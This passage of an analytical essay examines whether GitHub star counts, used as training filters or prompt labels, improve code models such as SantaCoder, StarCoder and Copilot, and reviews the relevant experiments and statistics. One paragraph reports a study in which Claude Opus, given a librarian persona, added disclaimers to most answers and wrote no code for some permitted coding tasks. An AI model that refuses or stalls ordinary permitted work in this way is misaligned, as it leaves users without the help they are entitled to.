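The last column estimates how many times each model went through its training set. At about 3 bytes per token, the baseline's 268 GB comes to 89 billion tokens and the starred files to 28 billion. The true number of passes is probably a little higher. The cutoffs for "unusually few" characters per token were between 2.5 and 2.9, so the average file likely had more than 3, which would mean fewer tokens in each training set. At 3.5 bytes per token, the model with the star filter would have gone through its data about five times.

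The researchers tested the models on HumanEval and MBPP in Python and on versions translated into Java and JavaScript. They also removed single lines from working solutions and had the models fill them in. Only an exact copy of the missing line counts as correct, so a different line that works just as well counts as a failure. The table gives each score in percent, first for the baseline and then for the model with the star filter.

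| Test | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 10 → 8 | 12 → 8 | 12 → 10 |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 35 → 30 | 33 → 30 | 36 → 31 |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 23 → 18 | 25 → 19 | 27 → 24 |
| MBPP, pass@100 | 54 → 49 | 64 → 59 | 67 → 63 |
| Filling in one line | 64 → 54 | 61 → 57 | 42 → 37 |

Every score fell. Ben Allal and colleagues report a drop in pass@100 of 3 to 6 points, though the rounded figures here show 3 to 5. The drops in pass@1 look similar in points but are proportionally larger. On the JavaScript version of HumanEval, pass@1 fell by a third.

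SantaCoder trained one model per filter, so chance could account for part of any difference. The characters-per-token filter gives a rough idea of how large that part might be, because it removed only about 5% of the data. None of its HumanEval or MBPP scores differed from the baseline by more than 2 points. The star filter lowered pass@100 by more than that in all six comparisons.

The star filter did help with one task, writing docstrings for Python functions. Its model scored 18.04 on a measure of how closely the wording matches a human-written docstring, against the baseline's 17.67. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of Python in the filtered data, 32% instead of 28%. The other models' scores fit that explanation. The model with the comment filter, at 30% Python, scored 17.81, and the two at 28 to 29% scored about the same as the baseline. But the larger share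 of Python makes the star filter's results on Python problems look worse, since its model trained on more Python than the baseline and still solved fewer problems.

### Is the filtered training set just too small?

The star filter removed 69% of the data, while the others removed between 5% and 20%. The star-filtered model may have done worse simply because it had less code. Ben Allal and colleagues think data quality mattered too, since the two models' HumanEval scores diverged early in training.

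This is a reasonable reply, but its strength depends on what "early" means. By the estimate above, the model with the star filter finished its first pass through its data after about 28 billion tokens, nearly a quarter of the way through training. Until then, both models were being trained only on new files, so any gap that opened must have come from the choice of files. Repetition could partly explain a gap that opened later.

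The final scores are harder to interpret. By the end of training, the baseline had gone through all the files, including the starred ones, about 1.3 times, while the other model had gone through the starred files more than four times. The comparison is therefore between three extra passes over starred code and a little more than one pass over code with few or no stars, which was more useful.

Repetition on this scale doesn't ruin a model. The final SantaCoder model was trained on 236 billion tokens, using both the comment filter and the stricter removal of near-duplicates. If the two filters overlapped only by chance, about 173 GB of code remained, and training passed over it about four times. The model solved 49% of the Python HumanEval problems within a hundred attempts, compared with 37% or 38% for the models trained on half as many tokens with only one of the two filters. However, it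 also had about twice as much distinct code as the model with the star filter, which may still have been held back by a shortage of new code.

The cleanest control would be a model trained on a random 83 GB of the baseline data, with the same mix of languages as the starred files. If it did as badly as the star-filtered model, the size of the training set would explain the result. Ben Allal and colleagues report no such run, which would have taken three more days on the same hardware.

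### OpenCoder's lower loss and worse results

In *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on the original data and the other only on files from repositories with at least five stars. The model trained on the unfiltered data again did better. They show the gap only in a chart, and their account of the test doesn't include the size of the filtered set or the number of training tokens. The result strengthens the case that star filters do harm, but it's open to the same objection about data size.

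They also compared the models' training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the tokens it trains on. The model with the star filter had the lower loss. This may seem odd for the worse model, but each model's loss refers to its own training data, and some data are easier to predict. Write P for the distribution of the training data and Q for the model:

loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the data, or how unpredictable they are even for a perfect model. D(P‖Q), the divergence, is the extra loss from the model's imperfections. A filter that leaves data that are more alike lowers H(P), so the loss can fall even if the model is no better at programming.

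Suppose programmers solve some kind of problem equally often with a loop and with recursion, where a function calls itself. A perfect model of this choice has a loss of 1 bit. If 90% of starred files use a loop, a perfect model of those files has a training loss of only 0.47 bits. But on test problems that need each method half the time, its average loss is 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for the model of all files.

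Huang and colleagues explain their result by assuming that starred files are of better quality but less diverse, and that the loss of diversity outweighs the gain in quality. Repetition could also explain the low training loss, since a model predicts files better when it has already seen them several times.

Stars also may not indicate code quality. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (2026) found almost no correlation between upvotes and code quality in 265,363 notebooks. The correlation was 0.015 for scores from Pylint, an automatic checker for Python, and −0.079 for a score based on machine learning practice. Upvotes on notebooks differ from stars on repositories, but both are easy ways to show approval, and one might expect both to track quality.

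To support the diversity explanation, Huang and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the files and found that the star filter changed their distribution considerably. They also suggest that one can predict the harm from such a plot without any training. That seems too strong, because the same paper treats tighter clustering and fewer outliers as signs of better data when it uses a similar plot to compare its own dataset with the Stack v2. A plot can show that a filter has changed the data, but finding out whether the change is good still requires training a model.

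OpenCoder's experiment on duplicates is better evidence that variety matters more than volume. OpenCoder removed duplicates from GitHub's Python code in two ways. Comparing whole repositories left 99.5 billion tokens, including 52 billion in exact copies of other files. Comparing individual files left 32.7 billion tokens. A model trained on the smaller set did much better on HumanEval and MBPP. That set was about two thirds smaller, roughly the proportion that SantaCoder's star filter removed, but most of the difference consisted of copies.

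HumanEval and MBPP may favor models trained on unfiltered code. Their short exercises resemble coursework and practice code, much of which a star filter removes, giving large projects more weight. If this is the main reason for the drop in scores, a model trained on starred code might do better on work in large codebases than these scores suggest, though neither experiment tested that.

OpenCoder's final pipeline still uses stars, but only to choose between exact duplicates, which made up about 75% of the files that Huang and colleagues collected. From each group of duplicates, they kept the copy from the repository with the most stars, preferring the latest version. This doesn't reduce the diversity of the training set, because the copies are identical.

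### Star thresholds in other models

PolyCoder, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 2022, was also trained only on starred repositories. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* reports that each had at least 50 stars, a much higher threshold than SantaCoder's. After cleaning, the training data contained 254 GB of code in 12 languages from 147,095 repositories. PolyCoder predicted unseen C code better than every other model in the comparison, including Codex, so evidently a strict star filter doesn't prevent good results, at least in one language. But without a second PolyCoder trained on unfiltered code, one can't tell whether the filter helped.

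The most favorable test is in *Dolma*, where Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe a training collection of three trillion tokens, 411 billion of them code. They started with cleaning rules from RedPajama, an earlier open dataset, that mainly remove data files and generated text. They then added rules they credit to StarCoder, which drop repositories with few or no stars, files with too few or too many comments, and web pages with little code in them. In tests with 1.2-billion-parameter models, the combined rules improved predictions of code and scores on a set of general tasks such as answering questions.

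This result doesn't isolate the effect of stars, because all the new rules were added at the same time. The comment rule could account for some of the gain, since a similar rule slightly improved most of SantaCoder's scores. The tests also didn't require the models to write working programs, and Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully measure the effect of code data without tests that do.

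It is also doubtful that StarCoder's own training data went through a star filter. Li and colleagues report that filtering and removing benchmark problems reduced the number of Python files from 12.96 million to 12.87 million, a loss of less than 1%. Judging by SantaCoder's data, excluding repositories without stars would have removed far more.

Some developers use stars to select only certain types of training data. *Seed-Coder* (2025), the technology company ByteDance's report on its 8-billion-parameter code models, describes 74 million commits (recorded changes to a project) from 140,000 repositories. Each repository has at least 100 stars, 10 forks (copies made by other users), 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. The model learns to predict which files a programmer changed and how, given the description of the change and some of the surrounding project.

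For ordinary code files, ByteDance used a learned quality score instead. A large language model rated 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, and the company trained a smaller model to imitate those ratings. It then dropped only the lowest-scoring files, about 10% of all files, to preserve diversity.

It makes sense to treat the two types of data differently. A history of changes, like a star count, belongs to a whole repository, and it is most useful when the project has users who report bugs and maintainers who fix them. Losing real projects with few stars also matters less to a developer who needs some good histories than to one who wants broad coverage of everything people program.

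Star thresholds remain common for software-engineering data in reports from 2026. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) takes bug reports, proposed changes and commits from repositories with more than 10 stars. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also excludes repositories with few stars from its software-engineering data. For training coding agents, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) requires at least 500 stars and five contributors for one group of Python repositories, but selects the other group by package downloads.

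Developers differ on whether to filter ordinary code by stars. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) uses a minimum of 10 stars as a first check on the repositories its developers collected from GitHub, despite the results of SantaCoder and OpenCoder. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash instead used OpenCoder's cleaning rules, which don't include a star threshold, and loosened them to accept code files with up to six violations. This kept a wider variety of code and gave the best overall benchmark results of the settings they tried.

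### Learned quality scores

Apparently no published test directly compares stars with learned scores, which seem a natural replacement because they can judge each file separately. The closest recent work, *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (Xing, Xie and colleagues, 2026), suggests that learned scores have problems too.

Xing and colleagues trained a model with about one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of StarCoder's data. They then measured the influence of 20,000 further files, one at a time. For a file x, a model M and a set of test problems with solutions D:

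influence of x = L(D | M) − L(D | M after one training step on x)

L is the model's loss on the solutions, so a positive influence means the file made the model better at predicting them. Further training on the half of the files with the highest influence generally gave better results than training on the other half, which suggests that the measure is useful.

Two common quality scores were poor predictors of a file's influence. Perplexity, which is low when a model finds a file easy to predict, had no consistent relation to influence across the test tasks. The other score was GPT-4o's rating of each file's educational value, from 1 to 5. Average influence tended to fall slightly as this rating rose from 1 to 4. One training step on one file is very different from a full training run on a filtered collection, but a rating that sounds sensible to people evidently need not identify the files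 that help a model most.

A file's influence also depended heavily on the task. Files that helped with HumanEval problems tended to slightly hurt performance on DS-1000, a benchmark of data science problems in Python. The correlation between a file's influence on the two benchmarks was −0.11 for the Python version of HumanEval and lower for the versions in other languages. Any single ranking of files, whether by stars or by a learned score, will therefore suit some tasks better than others. Researchers could test star counts the same way with little extra work, since StarCoder's developers had them for their training data.

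### What a harmful filter implies for a star label

A model trained with star labels still learns from the 69% of the code that SantaCoder's filter removed, so the poor results of star filters don't show that star labels are useless.

Those results do matter, though, because the two methods aim at the same distribution. Write h for "five or more stars". A model trained only on starred files learns p(code | h). A model trained with labels should also follow p(code | h) when the prompt contains the label for h. If both models learned this distribution perfectly, they would write the same code. The baseline, with no label, learned a mixture, which in SantaCoder's data was roughly:

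p(code) = 0.31 × p(code | h) + 0.69 × p(code | not h)

The weights are shares of the text by volume. The filter results could have different implications for labels, depending on why the filtered models did worse than models trained on this mixture.

Perhaps the models trained only on starred repositories saw too few different problems and solutions to learn to program well. A model trained with star labels doesn't have this problem. But perhaps starred code is further from what the benchmarks test. In that case, a high star label would make the model's output less suited to the benchmarks, and leaving the label out might give better scores.

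The early divergence in SantaCoder's training fits both explanations, since a narrow selection of files can limit a model's performance long before training runs out of new files. Either way, keeping code with few or no stars helped on the short exercises in these tests, which weakens the simplest argument for a high star label, that popular repositories hold the most useful code.

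## StarCoder: five star bins, each field shown one time in five

In May 2023, a few months after the SantaCoder experiment, BigCode released StarCoder. This time BigCode used star counts as labels instead of as a filter. Apparently nobody has published a test of whether asking StarCoder for highly starred code gives better programs.

The general model, StarCoderBase, has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens. StarCoder is the same model after further training on 35 billion tokens of Python. According to BigCode's *StarCoder Training Dataset*, the data contained about 250 billion tokens, mostly code with some GitHub issues, notebooks and commits, so StarCoderBase's training made about four passes through it.

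### The template

Li and colleagues put up to three fields before the code, always in the same order: the repository's name, the file's name and its star bin. With all three, the invented file from the beginning would look like this:

```
[reponame]acme/textkit[filename]src/textkit/slug.py[gh_stars]1000+
def slugify(title):
    ...
```

The square brackets stand for angle brackets, and each bracketed name is a single sentinel token. The file name can include folders, as in an example prompt in the paper.

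The five star bins are 0, 1–10, 10–100, 100–1000 and 1000+. Li and colleagues used bins to keep the model from overfitting to exact star counts. A count such as 11,683 may belong to only one repository, so the model could use it to identify that project and memorize its code without learning anything about popular repositories in general.

The bins overlap at the edges, so a repository with exactly 10 or exactly 100 stars fits two of them. The paper doesn't specify which label these repositories got, but readers can find the exact limits in BigCode's published preprocessing code, which includes the step that adds the fields. Few files are affected. In SantaCoder's data, repositories with five to nine stars held about 5% of the code, or roughly 1% for each star count, and those with exactly 10 probably held less.

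It matters more that a user writes the label exactly as it appeared in training. StarCoder's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, separates numbers into digits. All the labels except "0" therefore start with the same token, "1", and the model can tell them apart only by what follows. A bare "1000" is not one of the labels, but lzwjava's *StarCoderData Corpus Overview*, an AI-generated introduction to the dataset, recommends that prompt for better code without citing a test. It also gives "42" as an example of a star field, which is not a label either.

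BigCode also rearranged the code in half of the code files for fill-in-the-middle training. Half of these files had the order beginning, end, middle, and the other half had the end first. This left the header in place, so a prompt for filling a gap should start with the header, followed by the code around the gap with its markers. If BigCode chose these files independently of the headers, about 10% of all code files had both a star label and rearranged code.

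### How often each field appears

Li and colleagues wanted StarCoder to work without metadata too, so they included each field with a probability of only 0.2, independently of the other two. The probability of any particular set of j fields is then:

0.2ʲ × 0.8³⁻ʲ

| Fields before the code | Share of files |
|---|---|
| None | 51.2% |
| Repository name only | 12.8% |
| File name only | 12.8% |
| Stars only | 12.8% |
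| Repository name and file name | 3.2% |
| Repository name and stars | 3.2% |
| File name and stars | 3.2% |
| All three | 0.8% |

Just over half of the files have no header, 38.4% have exactly one field, 9.6% have two and 0.8% have all three. The star label appears on 20% of files and is the only field on 64% of those.

The training data had 12.87 million Python files, so about 2.6 million should have a star label and about 103,000 should have a full header.

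BigCode seems to have chosen once, at random, which fields to show for each file and saved the result. In *starcoder_cleaned*, a cleaned version of the training data, vikp mentions removing extra tags, such as the repository name tag, from the start of some files. If the headers were already in the stored text, each file had the same header, or none, on all four passes of StarCoderBase's training.

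With a new draw on each pass, 59% of the files (1 − 0.8⁴) would have had a star label at least once over four passes, and about 3.2% would have had a full header. The model would also have seen many files both with and without the label. It might have learned the labels better this way, but BigCode reports no experiment testing this.

### Prompting with a full header

Only one training file in 125 had all three fields, while a star label alone was 16 times as common. StarCoder may well combine the fields sensibly, since each appeared much more often on its own, but a user who wants to specify only popularity is safer leaving out the other two.

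The repository name can also make the star label redundant. All the files under one repository name have the same star count, so a model that knows the repository learns nothing more from the label:

p(code | name, stars) = p(code | name)

For a famous project, the star label might have little effect on a well-trained model's output. Training never paired a famous name with a "0", and it's hard to predict what StarCoder would do with that combination. The label could matter more for an invented name like "acme/textkit", because the training data contained no code from that project.

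A user can also leave out the header entirely. Because BigCode omitted the fields at random, a model that has learned the data perfectly would then write code from a weighted average of the five bins:

p(code | prompt) = Σ p(bin | prompt) × p(code | prompt, bin)

Pass@1 is the probability that a single program works, so the same average applies to it. The score without a label must lie between the scores for the best and worst labels, so for each problem at least one label should do at least as well as no label. The best label for HumanEval could conceivably be "0" rather than "1000+", because the star filters in SantaCoder and OpenCoder made models worse at short exercises.

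In practice the rule would hold only roughly, because Li and colleagues measured pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely and distorts the average.

### How far a label can move the output

Bayes' rule limits how much a label can do. Write m for the label again:

p(code | m) = p(code) × p(m | code) / p(m) ≤ p(code) / p(m)

The inequality holds because the probability p(m | code) can't exceed 1. Suppose "1000+" applies to 5% of files and "0" to 45%. Then "1000+" can make a program at most 20 times as likely as it would be without a label, while "0" can make it at most 2.2 times as likely. The common label can change the output less because unlabelled code already consists largely of files from that bin.

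Training also rewards the model only weakly for learning what the star labels mean. Knowing which of five bins a file belongs to provides at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information, so on average a star label can't reduce the loss on a whole file by more than that. If a file has 1,000 tokens and the model's loss is one bit per token, the reduction is at most 0.23%. A file name can reduce the loss much more, since it often indicates what the code is for.

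Still, a bit or two can make a visible difference if it all goes into one decision. Raising the probability of a careful version of a function from 20% to 43% takes only 1.1 bits. The star label could therefore be useful despite the small total, though that total makes it plausible that StarCoder learned the label crudely.

### Where the star count comes from

StarCoder's code comes from the Stack, which stores each distinct file once even if many repositories contain it. BigCode therefore had to decide which repository's star count to use.

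In BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, the columns that describe each file include "max_stars_repo_name", the name of the most starred repository that contains the file; "max_stars_repo_path", the file's path in that repository; and "max_stars_count", that repository's number of stars. BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack Metadata* gives the same rule for the star count, which is the maximum over all repositories that contain the file.

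The main card also contradicts this by stating that, for a file in several repositories, the dataset shows only the first repository in alphabetical order. That sentence is probably left over from an earlier version, since the column names and the second card both support the maximum.

The column list in *starcoderdata*, a small clone of StarCoder's own training set, shows that the training set has the same columns. *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow*, Stanford CRFM's transparency report on the model, also points readers to "max_stars_repo_name" for repository names. The three columns match the three header fields, so all the fields in a header almost certainly describe the same repository.

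Taking the maximum pushes widely copied files into the high bins. BigCode downloaded 51.76 billion files from GitHub, of which 5.28 billion were distinct, an average of almost ten copies each. If a fraction q of repositories have more than 1,000 stars, and a file is in k repositories chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them has more than 1,000 stars is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 1%, this is 1% for a file in one repository, 9.6% for a file in ten and 63% for a file in a hundred. Real copies aren't spread at random, and the average combines many files that have no copies with a few that have thousands, but the direction of the effect is clear.

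For a library, this is mostly an improvement. If hundreds of small projects contain identical copies of it, the copies get the star count of the original project, as long as the original is the most popular. The result is less sensible for boilerplate. A default settings file that a tool generates for every new project gets a high count as soon as one famous project includes it, even though the file doesn't show how that project's programmers write code.

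The rule covers only exact copies. BigCode also grouped near-duplicates, files with a similarity of at least 0.85, and kept one file from each group. About 40% of the permissively licensed files were exact or near-duplicates. Neither card describes a preference for the copy with the most stars. If a student copies a file from a library with 20,000 stars into a repository with no stars, changes one line, and BigCode keeps that version, nearly the same code gets the label "0" instead of "1000+".

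The latest version of the dataset, the Stack v3, avoids this problem. When files are near-duplicates, its training set keeps the one from the repository with the most stars, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. The full collection, Hugging Face's *stack-v3-full*, stores star counts with the repositories and keeps file contents separately, so developers can apply a different rule.

BigCode found StarCoder's repositories in an archive of GitHub events from January 2015 to March 2022, and the Stack records when each repository's first and last star events took place. This suggests that BigCode counted the stars from the same archive. If so, the counts leave out stars from before 2015, and a project that became famous in late 2022 is still labeled as obscure.

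### Has anyone tested the star label?

No published comparison of StarCoder's programs under a high star label, a low one and none seems to exist.

The first version of the StarCoder paper, from May 2023, and the final version, from December, contain the same template. In both, Li and colleagues report only one test of a header, which was a file name followed by a comment, with no star label. The final version also has sample prompts for GitHub issues, notebooks and code changes, but none for stars.

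BigCode's other material is no more helpful. Li's slides from August 2023, *Open and responsible development of Large Language Models for code*, show the file-name prompt next to the benchmark results but the template only among the extra slides at the end. The examples in BigCode's model card start directly with code, and the card lists HumanEval scores with and without the file-name prompt. In *Special tokens*, a thread on the model's discussion page, kostyamyasso2002 asked what the sentinel tokens were for, and the replies explained only fill-in-the-middle.

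Full-text searches of research papers for the star token, and general web searches for prompts that use it, found no later test either. They didn't cover discussion sites such as Reddit and Hacker News, where someone may have posted an informal test.

The missing star test would be fairly easy to run. Cerebras's script for running BigCode's evaluation software can put a prefix before every prompt, so the test would need only one run of HumanEval per label, as with InCoder.

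The "1000+" label must be compared with a low label as well as with no header, because adding any header might change the score. Li and colleagues noticed that StarCoder sometimes gave an empty solution, such as a comment telling the reader to insert code. A header could reduce these failures, whatever the number of stars, by making the prompt look more like the start of a real source file. If "1000+" beat no header but only tied with "0", the improvement would be due to the header itself rather than the star count.

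One could also test steering without generating any programs. Take a real bug and its fix, such as the pairs from Java projects that Jesse and colleagues used, and compute the probability of each version after "1000+" and after "0". If StarCoder associates stars with correctness, the high label should favor the fix more than the low label does:

p(fix | 1000+) / p(bug | 1000+) > p(fix | 0) / p(bug | 0)

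A high star label could pass this test on average and still have little practical use, because the model might still give the buggy version a higher probability in most pairs.

It is also unknown whether the headers made StarCoder better for people who never use them. StarCoderBase beat the other open multi-language code models that Li and colleagues tested, but it also differed from them in training data, length of training and often size. BigCode does not report training a second StarCoderBase on the same files without headers, which would have been an expensive comparison because it would have taken another 24 days on 512 graphics processors.

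## Prompting with a file name or an author name

StarCoder's star label may be untested, but its developers tested another field of the header, the file name. In the first version of the StarCoder paper, Li and colleagues put the same two lines before every benchmark problem and gained seven percentage points on HumanEval. Two years earlier, another group had varied the name of the file's author in prompts for GitHub Copilot. An author's name is more like a star label than a file name is, since a famous programmer's name also suggests popular code.

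### The StarCoder prompt

With square brackets again standing for angle brackets, the two lines were:

```
[filename]solutions/solution_1.py
# Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise
```

The first line is a metadata header with only a file name, a form that appeared on about one in eight of StarCoder's training files. The second is an ordinary Python comment. Li and colleagues also tried the prefix on StarCoderBase and on CodeGen-16B-Mono, an open Python model of similar size. CodeGen has no token for file names, so its prefix was only the comment. The table gives pass@1 in percent, without and with the prefix.

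| Model | Prefix | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | File name and comment | 33.6 → 40.8 | 52.7 → 49.5 |
| StarCoderBase | File name and comment | 30.4 → about the same | not reported |
| CodeGen-16B-Mono | Comment only | 29.3 → 28.1 | not reported |

Without the prefix, StarCoder practically tied on HumanEval with OpenAI's code-cushman-001, which scored 33.5%. The prefix put StarCoder well ahead, but Li and colleagues report no prefixed score for code-cushman-001. In their text, they discuss the gain on HumanEval but not the loss on MBPP.

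### Empty solutions

The prefix was meant to prevent the empty solutions that StarCoder sometimes gave, such as a lone placeholder comment or Python's "pass" statement, which does nothing. Li and colleagues saw this in every model they evaluated. A programmer who got such an answer would reword the request, but a benchmark doesn't allow that.

StarCoder may have learned to leave solutions blank from programming exercises in its training data. HumanEval problems look a lot like exercises with a space for the student's answer, and a model trained to continue files will sometimes leave that space empty.

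A file in a folder called "solutions" probably contains a finished exercise. As an invented example, suppose that a model would otherwise leave 15% of exercises blank, and that this path is ten times as common on finished exercises as on blank ones. By Bayes' rule, including the path in the prompt would lower the chance of a blank to 0.15 × 0.1 / (0.15 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 1), or 1.7%. The path could therefore nearly eliminate blanks without making the finished programs any better.

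One can work out how common blanks must have been for this to explain the whole gain. Let e be the share of empty programs and s the pass rate of all the others:

pass@1 = (1 − e) × s

If the prefix removed every empty program and left s unchanged, then 1 − e = 33.6 / 40.8, so e, the share of programs that were empty without the prefix, is about 18%. Li and colleagues mention "several cases" but give no rate. They could easily have checked their explanation by counting the empty programs with and without the prefix.

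The explanation also can't account for the result on MBPP, where StarCoder's score fell by 3.2 points. An empty program always fails, so replacing it with anything else can't lower the score. Something else about the prefix or the settings must have caused the drop, and it may also have raised or lowered the HumanEval score.

### Three changes at once

The file name, the comment and the sampling temperature all changed together. The prefixed run used a temperature of 0.1, while the ordinary scores came from 0.2. At temperature T, the model picks each token with a probability proportional to

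p(token)^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.2 raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the fifth power, and 0.1 raises it to the tenth. If a program's success depends on a choice between two tokens, and the model gives the right one a probability of 55%, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of picking it from 73% to 88%. If the model gives the right one 45%, the chance falls from 27% to 12%. Lowering the temperature therefore helps on some problems and hurts on others. CodeGen did slightly worse at the lower temperature with the comment, so that combination, at least, does not help every model.

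StarCoderBase is the more informative comparison because it had learned the same header format. If the file name or the comment generally led to better programs, StarCoderBase would probably benefit too. The two models differ only in StarCoder's further training on Python, so the gain seems to depend on something StarCoder learned from it. StarCoder may have left more exercises blank than StarCoderBase did, but no counts are published. In his slides, Li also lists the prefix as a fix for "# solution here" answers and notes that the other two models showed no similar gains.

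Li and colleagues also tried "a few" prefixes before settling on this one. Picking the best of several tends to exaggerate its benefit. If three useless prefixes each shifted the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of the three would gain 3.4 points on average. The usual safeguard is to test the chosen prefix on fresh problems. The closest test of that kind here is MBPP, where the score fell.

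The 7.2-point gain is equivalent to solving about 12 more of the 164 problems. If this test used 200 programs per problem, as the paper's other tests of open models did, random sampling would add a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points to the difference. So StarCoder almost certainly did better on these particular problems under the new settings.

We can be less sure that it would do better on other short exercises. If the 164 problems are a random sample of such exercises, the standard error of a single score p is at most √(p(1 − p)/164), which is 3.7 points for the lower score and 3.8 for the higher one. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of their difference could be as high as 5.3 points, and a gain of 7.2 points would not be convincing.

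But both scores come from the same problems, which usually makes the comparison more precise. If the prefix turned 12 failures into successes and changed nothing else, the standard error would be only 2.0 points. If it fixed 30 problems and broke 18 others, the gain would be the same but the standard error would be 4.2 points. The published totals don't distinguish between these cases.

Running HumanEval eight times, once for each combination of file name or none, comment or none, and temperature 0.1 or 0.2, would separate the effects of the three changes. A ninth run with a neutral file name, such as "src/main.py", would show whether the word "solution" matters or any file name works as well.

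In the paper's final version, Li and colleagues' table comparing Python scores has no row for the prompted model. A library record of the paper, filed under Li and Allal in September 2024, still has an abstract with the 40% score, though that abstract may come from the first version.

### Real file paths in Copilot

The path "solutions/solution_1.py" was the same for every problem, so it gave no information about the specific problem. Real paths often contain such information, and *Inside GitHub* (GitHub, 2023) describes how the company's engineers came to put the file's path at the top of Copilot's prompt.

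Early versions of Copilot sometimes suggested Python at the top of a new file in a C# project. The engineers first added a line naming the programming language, which helped at the top of a file but made no difference deep inside one, where the existing code already showed the language. About a month later they found that the file's path worked much better. Johan Rosenkilde, a researcher at GitHub, gives the example of a file called "connectiondatabase.py". The ending shows that the file is in Python, and the rest of the name suggests that it will need a database library.

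Rosenkilde says that the path improved quality "by a surprising margin". GitHub gives no figures, so one can't compare this with the StarCoder result. But an improvement is easy to believe, because the path, unlike a star label, supplies facts about the task that the model would otherwise have to infer.

Copilot apparently included the file path in its prompt as an ordinary comment. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is there a standard way to get meta-data like titles*, a user describes the format as two comment lines, one for the language and one for the path. So a model may be able to use a path without sentinel tokens, perhaps because programmers sometimes write such comments themselves.

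### Naming a popular author

*Asleep at the Keyboard* (2021), a study of Copilot's security by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, contains the published experiment most similar to a star-label test. The experiment kept the task fixed and made small changes to the prompt.

The prompt was the beginning of a small Python web application. Copilot had to write a function that removes an email address from all subscriptions in a database. The risk is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. Pearce and his coauthors collected up to 25 valid programs per prompt and used CodeQL, an automatic checker, to look for the vulnerability.

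Two of the prompts had an extra line naming the file's author. One named Andrey Petrov, lead author of urllib3, then Python's most popular third-party library. The researchers expected his name to help, since code that popular has probably been checked for security errors. The other named Pearce himself. The table shows these results with some of the other changes.

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs | Share |
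|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Author Andrey Petrov | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| Author Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Comment reworded | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Comment asks for "a secure manner" | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Secure database function added | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| Vulnerable database function added | 17 of 18 | 94% |

The names changed the results in the expected direction, but Petrov's name improved on the original prompt by only two programs. If Copilot's suggestions were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 73% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The gap between the two names is stronger evidence of an effect (p ≈ 0.03), but it is one of many possible comparisons and involves only two people.

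Changes that should be irrelevant also had sizeable effects. Rewording a comment without changing its meaning increased the number of vulnerable programs by four. Across all prompts except the two with author names and the two with an added function, 37% of programs were vulnerable. The original prompt's 24% may therefore have been low by chance, which would make Petrov's name look less useful than it was and Pearce's look more harmful.

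A better test would use several famous names and several obscure ones, with many more programs for each. Reliably detecting a real difference between 24% and 16% would require nearly 400 programs per prompt.

The added functions had by far the largest effect. Pearce and his coauthors call them the only notable exceptions to Copilot's fairly stable behavior, and suggest that the security of the surrounding database code is the strongest predictor of whether new code will be secure. This fits Chen and colleagues' experiment with buggy prompts. Nearby code is more direct evidence of how carefully someone programs than a name or a star count.

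### Tests from 2024 to 2026

No test from these years seems to vary only the path or only the repository name in a code model's prompt, though both still appear in prompts. The input in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) starts with the repository's name, continues with snippets from other files, each under its path, and ends with the unfinished file under its own path. The model must then infer what the programmer intends and write the next line.

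Researchers have more often tested personas, which are descriptions of a person added to the prompt. A persona usually describes the model's role or the user, not whoever wrote a file, so these tests are only loosely related to metadata headers. But they do show what happens when someone tries to get better code by describing a better programmer.

*Ocassionally Secure* (2024) compared several coding assistants and found that a security persona increased the number of vulnerabilities in Gemini's code, contrary to the trend elsewhere. The persona's effect on whether the code worked was less clear.

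In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve coding tasks with no persona, with one of two detailed biographies of engineers, or with the biography of a research librarian. None of the personas improved correctness, but the models already passed 92% and 97% of the tests without a persona, so a gain would have been hard to see.

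The personas changed the programs in other ways. With a minimalist engineer's biography, Opus wrote 30% less text, though that biography describes code that tends to be short. With the librarian's biography, Opus's correctness fell from 92% to 67%. It included a disclaimer about not being a programmer in 55 of 60 answers and wrote no code in 12. GPT-5.5 did neither. The biography contained no instruction to refuse, so Opus must have inferred how such a person would respond.

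Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, described the user in the prompt instead. They tested 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems, and compared each with a neutral prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correctness fell by 1.54 percentage points on average. The correctness of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose by 3.4 to 5.7% for every persona. Differences in style and maintainability were negligible, and security showed no systematic pattern.

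All 18 personas helped GPT-OSS, so much of the gain probably came from having a description in the prompt, whatever it said. Comparing a "senior developer" persona only with the neutral prompt could easily have made the word "senior" seem responsible for the gain.

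## StarCoder2 and later models: paths and repository names without stars

StarCoder2, which BigCode released in February 2024, has no star label. BigCode kept the other two fields of StarCoder's header, the repository name and file path, and placed each file alongside the rest of its repository. The metadata now mainly marks where one file ends and the next begins, and shows how the files are related.

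### The two templates

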